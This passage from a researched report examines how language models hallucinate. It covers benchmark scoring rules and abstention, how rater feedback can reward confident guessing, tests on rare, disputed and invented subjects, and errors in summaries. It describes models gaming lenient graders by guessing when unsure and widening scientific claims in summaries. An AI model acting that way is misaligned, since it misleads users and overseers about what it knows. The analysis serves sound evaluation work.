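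The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for all four models. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers, which the check cuts from 47 to 15 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's accuracy also falls, from 49 to 36 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might well discard a method that removed two-thirds of the errors. With a penalty of 1, the check improves every model's score.

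When the question states the rule, the check helps in every column with a penalty. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so in the no-penalty column the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers, which raised scores by only one or two points. Stating a penalty of 1 improved the models even without the check, which is a more useful finding. Grok 4, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

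Stating higher penalties did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at L = 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only at 75 per cent confidence or more. At L = 9, more than a tenth were wrong. The models were overconfident about the answers they gave, although Kalai and colleagues found that in all cases but one they abstained more as the threshold rose.

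These error rates don't show how often assistants err in everyday use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included. The experiment also did not train any model under the new scoring, so it shows that a stated rule would favour a cautious method, but not whether training with such rules would produce a cautious assistant.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident an answer must be, so a test without a stated confidence threshold is closer to real use. A model might learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a 90 per cent threshold but still guess when someone simply asks for a date. Sorting every response into right, wrong or abstention also leaves no room for an answer such as "I would guess 1837", which may be the most helpful response.

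### Where current models stand

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that does penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Models have to answer from memory. The net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals, so L is 1. The score runs from −100 to 100.

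The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. It leaves out correct answers, so a model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and got the last one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100 per cent.

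Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2 per cent and a hallucination rate of 72.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. These add up to about 140 per cent because the hallucination rate covers only the 32.8 per cent of questions that the model did not get right. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 24 per cent of all questions. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had a lower accuracy (65.4 per cent) and a lower hallucination rate (63.6 per cent). By the same arithmetic, the newer model's shares of right and wrong answers were both 1.8 percentage points higher, so the two models had the same net score (right answers minus wrong ones). If three points were deducted for each wrong answer, the older model would have scored higher.

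On the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12 per cent of all questions wrongly. That is roughly 57 per cent of the questions it did not get right, so even the most accurate model gives a false answer more often than not when it lacks the right one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, so each answered at most 4 per cent of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy.

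Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If a model with a 4 per cent hallucination rate got half of the questions right, it would get 2 per cent wrong and have a net score of 48, well below Fable 5.2. With a penalty of 9 per error, it would score 32 and Fable 5.2 about −29. A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, which its name suggests is very small, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent. OpenAI anticipated this in 2025 with the example of a question in Māori, which a small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline to answer, whereas one that has learned a little has to work out whether it has learned enough.

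Models have improved quickly over the past year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* (2025) reported that only four of 40 models had a positive net score. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13 points and had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 67 points probably understates the improvement.

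But newer models can guess more than older ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 beat its predecessor by seven points on the benchmark, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 per cent because it answered more often when uncertain. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer allows this, since any answer more likely to be right than wrong raises the expected score.

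Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its GPT-6 Astra announcement on launch day. Astra's rate went from 4.2 to 2 per cent, and the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Astra's rate was much lower than Sol's in both versions, by a factor of about three in the original and nearly five in the revision.

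### When people do the grading

Much of post-training has no answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model to predict which answer raters will prefer. The assistant then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Whether this discourages guessing depends on how many errors the raters notice.

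An adapted version of the threshold formula shows why. Suppose a rater catches a fraction c of wrong answers and takes off L points for each, but gives the rest the full point because they look right. A wrong answer then scores (1 − c) − cL on average, a penalty of c(1 + L) − 1. If L is 3 and the rater catches every error, the penalty is 3 and the model should answer only above 75 per cent confidence. If the rater catches half, the penalty is 1 and the threshold falls to 50 per cent. If the rater catches a quarter, the penalty is zero and any guess with some chance of being right raises the model's average score.

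The exact figures mean little, because real raters choose between answers instead of giving them points. But the example shows how people who prefer the truth can still train a model to guess. The effect should be worst on obscure subjects, where errors take the most work to find. Automated graders can have the same weakness. Kalai and colleagues note that language models acting as judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

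Raters may also prefer assertive and agreeable answers, though the evidence Wachter and colleagues cite for this bias dates from before 2025. If raters like an assertive tone for its own sake, a confident error can be rated above a correct answer that admits some doubt, so there is good reason to expect human ratings to encourage some false statements. We can't infer from this how many of a current assistant's errors come from those ratings, because raters also reward accuracy when they can recognise it.

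There is evidence that post-training helps overall. Kalai and colleagues count human feedback among the methods that reduce hallucination, and Vempala makes the same point about GPT-4. GPT-4 also became less calibrated after post-training, but that alone doesn't show that post-training worked, because a model that had merely become overconfident would lose calibration too.

GPT-5-mini provides more direct evidence. It declined 63 per cent of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt contained no scoring rule, but only 1.5 per cent when a single added instruction said that errors carried no penalty. The model's stored knowledge was the same in both runs, so in the first it had declined questions it could have answered. The older o4-mini hardly ever abstained in either run. The two models differ in more than their post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of what OpenAI changed.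 It does show that an assistant can, without being told to be careful, decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

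## Controlled tests: rare, disputed and non-existent subjects

SimpleQA shows how often models guess, but not which subjects make them guess wrongly. Other researchers have varied the subject, testing models on facts that rarely appear in the training text, facts on which sources disagree, and things that do not exist.

### Rare subjects

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's 2023 theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one. Each fact was a film record listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. The researchers copied each record a random number of times and drew 10,000 training examples from the copies. They set the singleton rate, the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once, by varying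 how unevenly they copied the records. Each trained model then generated 10,000 records.

As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. A bigram model makes these errors by splicing true records together. If two films share a director, the model may give one film the other's genre and year, because its prediction after the director's name doesn't depend on the film. The theorem's minimum hallucination rate is roughly the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration. Miscalibration also rose, so a hallucination rate of half the singleton rate is consistent with the theorem.

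Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older transformers, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies with details such as birth date, home town, college and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Models whose training data repeated more biographies hallucinated less and learned faster. This is better evidence of a cause than any comparison of commercial models, because the researchers set how often biographies were repeated. But the training set always had 10,000 examples, so more repetition also meant fewer different people.

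Repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times at the end of training cut T5-small's hallucination rate by about 40 per cent without changing the singleton rate. This was probably because the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and so drew less often on facts it had barely learned, which fits the theorem. But the same treatment increased hallucination in the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's assistants. Those models hallucinated 8 to 10 per cent less when the repetition came at the start of training.

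Studies of models trained on ordinary text support the same conclusion. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues linked a model's accuracy on a subject to the number of training documents that mention it, and Mallen and colleagues linked accuracy to the subject's popularity. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) repeated this kind of test in *NanoKnow*, using nanochat, a family of small models whose whole pretraining corpus of 97 million web documents is public. They took questions from Google searches and from a reading test based on Wikipedia, searched the corpus for documents that answered them, and used another language model to discard chance matches.

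The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 answering documents as on questions with one to five. When no document answered the question, one of these models gave the expected answer only about 1 per cent of the time. The smallest models, with 561 million adjustable values, got almost everything wrong however common the answer was. Supplying a passage that contained the answer raised the best models' accuracy on the Google questions from about 25 to 50 per cent, and weakened the link between accuracy and frequency without removing it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion adjustable values. In that model, the frequency of the subject mattered more than the frequency of the particular name used for it.

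Much larger models still do worse on rare subjects, but perhaps for a different reason. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, the model had to say where Oasis played their first gig and, in reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

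GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25 to 33 per cent. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 points in recall. Part of the overall gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since passing one of two storage tests is easier than passing all four questions. The same definitions apply to popular and rare facts, so they cannot explain why the models recalled rare facts so much less often. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they had not recalled directly.

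So a model sometimes gives a wrong answer about a rare subject even though it learned the fact. But Wikipedia is a favourable case, because developers often give it extra weight in training. A model is much less likely to store a date that appears only in one local obituary.

### Disputed subjects

Suppose that 60 per cent of the texts about a battle date it to 12 May and the rest date it to 14 May. A model that matches its training text gives 12 May a probability of 0.6. If it always picks the most likely token, it prints 12 May every time. If the majority is wrong, a quick search may not help the reader, because most of the pages it finds will repeat the mistake.

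A model can also blend the accounts. If it chose the death toll independently of the date, 48 per cent of its answers (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) would combine the date from one account with the death toll from the other. Modern models avoid much of this because they learn which details belong together. When they do blend accounts, a reader who checks each detail separately will find a source for it, but no source supports the whole sentence.

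Even a correct answer can hide a dispute, because a reader who sees only one date has no reason to look further.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours truth over error by training small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million adjustable values assigned it 59 per cent. When every error followed the same false rule, the model assigned it 49 per cent, and models of up to three billion values showed no preference either.

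When the errors were consistent, the model's preference depended on how common they were. It preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when errors outnumbered correct solutions by three to two, and in 90 per cent at four to one. Krestnikov found the same lack of preference for the truth in ordinary prose. In half of the training paragraphs from Wikipedia, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", with similar swaps for other names. The models preferred the original to the altered version in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs.

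A popular misconception resembles the false rule more than the random errors, because people repeat it in much the same form. The experiments therefore suggest that prediction alone will not correct it. But the models were tiny by current standards and had no post-training. They also favoured the correct solution over one false rule, giving it 56 per cent of the probability, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

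In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 finished models on real disagreements. They searched little-used web pages for conflicting accounts of the same fact and kept a conflict only if independent sources supported both sides. One of the resulting 1,094 questions asks for Mother Teresa's reported birth date, which some pages give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The models had to answer from memory.

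The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4 per cent of the questions, gave only one for 45.3 per cent and failed on 2.4 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both for 45 per cent. Its score was 14 percentage points lower with reasoning switched off, so reasoning often helped it recall the second account. For 206 questions, no model gave every account.

The missing account was often the less common one. Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a public web corpus supported each account. Models gave both accounts more often when the less common one had more support, and gave just one more often when the more common one did. These are only associations, since the corpus is not any particular model's training data.

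The benchmark measures whether a reader learns that sources disagree, and even the strongest models often leave that out. A 52 per cent score therefore does not mean that 48 per cent of the answers were wrong. Some rejected answers may have been better than the accepted ones, because one of two published dates can be a mistake.

Models can also confuse one subject with another. *RPDR* (2026) describes a tendency to mix up rare facts with more popular ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a biography that fitted both people, then added a fact that ruled one out. One illustration describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still choose Einstein because his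 link to relativity is so strong.

Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many cases the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so it had the information but did not apply it. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model following the stronger association, but they observed only its answers, not its internal process.

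The prompt can also conflict with the training text. If a user's document says that the capital of Poland is London, a model may answer with either city. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models favoured the memorised answer more often when the fact was more frequent in training. In its own tests, this effect varied between models, and rephrasing the question could change the result substantially. The same conflict can occur when a well-known fact has changed and the user supplies the new version.

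### Subjects that do not exist

Any specific information a model gives about an invented subject must be made up, so errors are much easier to identify than in tests that need an answer key. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 such subjects by recombining parts of real names and terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any that appeared in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models whether each one existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. The table shows how often models did not abstain, for a sample of about a thousand invented terms.

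| | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |

Most models did far better when asked directly whether the term existed. A question about the term's meaning presumes that it exists, and the models usually answered as if it did. When asked for the location of the fictitious Delta Air train crash, Gemma 3 placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave another name for it.

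The figures overstate how bad some of the answers about meaning are. A term such as "levamisole dermatitis" names a drug and a skin condition, so a model could explain it sensibly without having seen it before. Jung and Gonen count such an explanation as a hallucination unless the model makes clear that it is guessing from the parts of the term, in which case they count it as an abstention. Answers that give a place or date are harder to excuse. Web searches also suggested that 4.6 per cent of the checked subjects did exist, but removing them did not change the findings.

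A low rate does not always reflect good judgment, because the models that most often rejected invented subjects, including Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more questions about common ones. Abstentions can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 by hand and found that 11 included false information about something related.

Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, results mostly improved up to 14 billion parameters, then got worse at 32 billion. The reasoning models in the test invented more than most of the others, but the models differed in many other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause. GPT-OSS 20B invented less at medium reasoning effort than at low. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources on this question and found no matched comparison in which a change improved reasoning and made a model less factually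 reliable.

The invented subjects seem to be a fair stand-in for rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject type, abstention rates for invented and rare subjects correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common subjects. Progress on invented names has been limited in software too. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) found that five models from late 2025 and early 2026 invented 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned, about the same share as the commercial models of 2024.

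A model may also invent things about documents in its prompt. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced RIKER, a test that generates leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from a database of made-up facts. Because the database is complete, Roig could be certain that some questions had no answer, such as questions about people who appear in none of the documents or about a pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The next table shows how often five of the models answered such questions anyway, with different amounts of text in the prompt.

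| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% | 15.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.4% | 47.1% | 48.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% |

Longer prompts had no consistent effect. Of the eleven models that Roig tested at all three lengths, seven invented answers less often at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, and four did so more often. The shortest test had only about 11 of these questions, each asked eight times, so one question could move a model's rate by nine points. The longer tests also used different documents and questions. GLM-4.6's jump to 78.6 per cent is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but its accuracy on ordinary questions collapsed at the same length, so inventing answers was part of a wider failure.

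A model could be good at finding facts and still invent them. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B correctly answered 91 per cent of the questions about single documents, but made up an answer to 41 per cent of the questions that had no answer.

### Signals of familiarity

The way models handle names may be part of the reason they explain terms they would have rejected if asked directly. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando and colleagues found patterns in the internal activity of Google's Gemma models that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it cannot, for subjects such as athletes and films. When they artificially strengthened the pattern for unknown names, the model declined questions about famous people. Strengthening the pattern for known names made it invent facts about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The patterns came from the model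 before post-training, which suggests that post-training repurposed an existing signal.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Activity that leads the model to decline is on by default, and a familiar name suppresses it. The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name.

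A half-known name can suppress a model's default of declining to answer, even when the model doesn't have the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that other people had written. The researchers think it recognised Karpathy's name but could not recall which papers he had written. If this is right, the riskiest subjects may be those that appear a few times in a model's training data, rather than those that never appear. Invented names made from familiar pieces, such as "Delta Air", might have the same effect, though Jung and Gonen did not examine the models' internal workings to check. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model, and the tracing method reveals only part of what happens inside it.

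These findings qualify Hicks and colleagues' view that language models produce text without any concern for its truth, because a model's internal state contains some information about whether its answer is likely to be right. Developers can use this information, and the consistency check on SimpleQA did so without examining the internal state, by comparing two answers.

Pan and colleagues measured the perplexity of the answers to their disputed questions. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a low probability to a text. When perplexity was higher, Qwen3.6-27B gave both accounts less often and failed more often. This measure is more useful to researchers who already have the answers than to a user who is trying to find them.

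Because all of these signals reflect the model's training text, they can indicate that a subject is obscure but are much less likely to reveal a widespread falsehood. Krestnikov's models assigned about the same probability to a consistent false rule as to the truth, so low confidence would not have revealed the error.

### From test questions to real ones

None of these tests measures how often people ask about rare, disputed or non-existent things. If one question in a hundred concerned something that does not exist, a model that invented answers to 40 per cent of those questions would add only 0.4 false answers per hundred questions overall.

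Real questions also come with more context. Two raters found PhantomBench's invented names for events, places and works less specific than real ones. A user is more likely to misremember the title of a real book than to ask about "entermolecule chemistry", and the most helpful reply would identify the book. PhantomBench counts a reply that openly suggests another title as an abstention, but gives no extra credit for suggesting the right one. If the model answers about a different book without saying so, the reader may not notice the switch, even when everything in the answer is true.

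## Comparisons with the source: errors in summaries

When a model summarises a document, the facts it needs are in the prompt, so it does not have to recall a rare name or choose between conflicting accounts. Models still make errors. Anyone who has the document can check for them, but only by going back to it, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose a report states that a nasal spray reduced sneezing over eight weeks in a trial of 200 adults with hay fever, and that 12 of them had nosebleeds. The trial and the faulty summaries below are invented.

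| Error | Faulty summary |
|---|---|
| Added fact | In a Danish trial of 200 adults, the spray reduced sneezing over eight weeks, but 12 had nosebleeds. |
| Contradiction | In 200 adults, the spray reduced sneezing over eight days, but 12 had nosebleeds. |
| Omission | In 200 adults, the spray reduced sneezing over eight weeks. |
| Widened claim | The spray relieves hay fever, though it can cause nosebleeds. |

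The trial may well have taken place in Denmark, but mentioning it is still a faithfulness error.

An omission is harder to catch, because everything that remains has support in the report. Software that checks each sentence of the summary against the source will miss the omission. Every summary also must leave something out, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the nosebleeds belonged in this one. A widened claim often starts as an omission. Without "adults" and "eight weeks", the sentence also covers children and whole summers.

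### Widened claims about science

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries for claims broader than those in the source texts. Ten models wrote the summaries, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They produced 4,300 from 200 abstracts in eight leading journals, four medical (such as *The Lancet*) and four multidisciplinary (such as *Nature*), and the other 600 from 100 full medical articles.

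Two coders marked whether each text, original or summary, contained a "generalised" conclusion. A conclusion counted as generalised if it had any of these features:

- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It was in the present tense, where the past tense would have confined it to the people studied.
- It recommended an action, for example that doctors should offer a therapy, where the original only described a benefit.

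A third researcher independently coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Peters and Chin-Yee report kappas of 0.79 to 0.95, far better agreement than the copy-editors reached on slop.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one. The researchers used a plain request, a prompt that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and a prompt that told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means they did not run the test.

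| | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The paper's headline figures look more dramatic than these counts because they are odds ratios. For LLaMA 3.3, for example, it reports an odds ratio of 39, but the share of texts with a generalised conclusion rose about four-and-a-half-fold, from 20 to 89 per cent.

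Within each family, newer models mostly did worse. LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3 are the cleanest comparison because the researchers ran both in the same way, and the number of generalised summaries rose from 51 to 89. ChatGPT-4.5 is the exception, with fewer than GPT-4 Turbo or ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters reward confident, widely applicable statements, so models learn to drop qualifications as developers tune them to be helpful. ChatGPT-4.5 was still a research preview, which fits this idea, but one model is weak evidence. The researchers tested the newer models in March 2025, so we can't tell from their counts whether the trend has continued in the models of 2026.

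They also conclude that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, and suggest using Claude to summarise science. The counts support this for Claude 2, which introduced a generalised conclusion 10 times in 200 summaries and removed one 13 times. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduced one in 22 of 100 summaries and removed one in only two. If it had been equally likely to do either, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Its total of 40 is almost the same as the 41 for ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralise.

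Asking for accuracy usually led to more summaries with generalised claims. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this with the way people told not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one, though they stress that nobody has tested the idea on models. Alternatively, the prompt may have produced longer summaries, which have more chances to include a generalised claim. One such claim is enough for a summary to count, and the statistical analysis did not adjust for length. The researchers also tried only one wording, so other ways of asking for accuracy might work better.

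Temperature is a setting that controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76 per cent, but most people who use a chatbot through its website cannot change it.

### One sentence about a diabetes drug

The counts do not measure how much a widened claim can matter. One of the abstracts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. It concluded that over 26 weeks dulaglutide "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" (keeping blood sugar in a healthy range) at weekly doses of 0.75 mg and 1.5 mg, whether or not the patients also took metformin or basal insulin. It also concluded that the drug had no effect on body mass index. In LLaMA 3.3's summary, dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving glycaemic control in this group.

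Changing "was" to "is" turns a result about the trial's participants into a lasting property of the drug. The summary also replaces "superior to placebo" with "effective", but a drug can beat a placebo and still work less well than the one a patient already takes. It omits the two doses and the 26-week duration, so a doctor reading it would not know that the result is limited to them. Nothing in the conclusion supports "safe", though the trial may have reported side effects elsewhere. "Treatment option" comes close to a recommendation. The summary also omits the finding on body mass index, which would interest a patient hoping to lose weight.

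Every name and number in the summary is correct, so someone looking for the usual signs of hallucination would find nothing. They would have to compare the summary with the original to see the mistake.

Other widened claims in the study are much milder. A trial of coffee drinkers found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, a change many editors would accept. Peters and Chin-Yee note that broad statements are often justified and can make science easier to follow. They did not judge whether the evidence supported the broad statements they counted. By their criteria, 88 of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals already contained a generalised conclusion. Such wording is normal in much of science, and the share of summaries that would mislead a reader is probably well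 below the figures in the table.

The models' changes nearly always made the claim broader, which matters more than how many changes there were. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o added a generalised conclusion to 48 medical summaries and dropped one from three. LLaMA 3.3 added one to 71 and dropped one from two. Careless compression would lose qualifications, but it would also lose some sweeping statements, so it does not easily explain this imbalance.

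### Are people any better?

For the 100 full articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where specialists summarise new medical studies for other doctors. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries. The specialists set a high standard, because university press offices and journalists have more reason to exaggerate, and earlier research has found that they often do. The comparison did not include the Claude models.

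Research on clinical texts has produced a more favourable result. Peters and Chin-Yee quote a 2024 study by Van Veen and colleagues, who found that summaries from their best models were "preferable to human summaries in terms of completeness and correctness". The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, which are closely related to some of the models that widened claims when summarising published research.

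Both findings can be right. Van Veen and colleagues adapted their models to the task, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee used models in the form available to the public. Readers' preferences also reflect the whole summary. They might prefer a model's summary because it includes a test result that the human writer left out, even if it changes "the patient reported no pain" to "the patient has no pain". A hospital therefore cannot infer from these preferences how many errors the preferred summary contains.

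### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, has run a leaderboard of errors in summaries since 2023. Vectara instructs each model to summarise a set of passages using only the information in them. A second model, called HHEM, compares each summary with its passage and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that do. Passages that a model declines to summarise do not count. Artificial Analysis uses the term "hallucination rate" for a different quantity, which leaves out correct answers.

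The original test used 1,000 articles, half of them shorter than about 220 words. Eventually the leading models' scores were so close, many with error rates of only one or two per cent, that the leaderboard was hardly useful for comparing them. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex. One example is an extract from a technical manual on how a processor starts up.

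Error rates rose sharply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had a rate of 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 per cent.

Vectara tested many of the same models again, so the rise does not mean that the models had become worse. It found higher error rates for longer and more complex articles, so the new articles explain at least part of the rise. But Vectara also rewrote the instructions and switched from a free version of HHEM to its commercial version to score the summaries. Without results for the old articles under the new scoring, nobody can work out how much each change contributed.

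Many of the models above 10 per cent are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models had higher rates on the old articles too. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* gives a rate of 14.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 3.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. For OpenAI's and Google's models, the difference between the two types was in the same direction but less than one percentage point.

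Vectara then tested whether the reasoning caused R1's errors. When it put R1's written reasoning into V3's prompt, V3's rate fell slightly, to 3.3 per cent. When it told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5 per cent. So reasoning can make summaries more faithful, and something else about R1 must explain its errors.

The company suggests that R1 "overhelps" by adding background. Given a short passage about *Weekly Idol* and its hosts, R1 described it as a South Korean television show, which is true but not in the passage. Given a police report about plants in "an elaborate grow house", R1 wrote that the plants were cannabis, which was also correct.

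To check this, five people reviewed 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, but judged 33 of R1's and seven of V3's to be benign, meaning that the added information was true or common sense. That leaves 13 harmful cases for R1 and 12 for V3. These results suggest that most of the gap between 14.3 and 3.9 per cent comes from benign additions, though they are not error rates for the two models, because Vectara picked pairs on which HHEM's verdicts differed.

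Whether such additions matter depends on the reader. They do no harm to someone who wants to know about a television show, but a lawyer summarising a witness statement cannot have the model write "cannabis" where the witness said "plants", even if the guess is a good one.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

In the same check, HHEM agreed with the human reviewers on 88 per cent of R1's summaries and 70 per cent of V3's. An ordinary language model, simply asked whether each summary contained hallucinations, agreed with them on 14 per cent of R1's and 63 per cent of V3's. Vectara presents these results as a reason to use HHEM, but it sells the detector and so has an interest in showing that it works.

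The comparison is weaker than it looks because the reviewers found a hallucination in 46 of R1's 50 summaries, so a program that flagged every one without reading it would have agreed with them 92 per cent of the time. A program that passed all of V3's summaries would have agreed with them 62 per cent of the time. The language model's 14 per cent is mostly due to its passing benign additions, which some users would also accept.

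*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) provides a more candid test, although most of the team worked at Vectara. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries that a detector flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The free version of HHEM scored between 64 and 77 per cent on three existing collections of summaries, but 53 per cent on a fourth, which has 75 articles and ten summaries of each. Researchers had chosen those articles because detectors, including HHEM, disagreed about them, so HHEM was bound to do badly. The best existing method reached only 69 per cent on that collection. The paper does not test the commercial version behind the current leaderboard.

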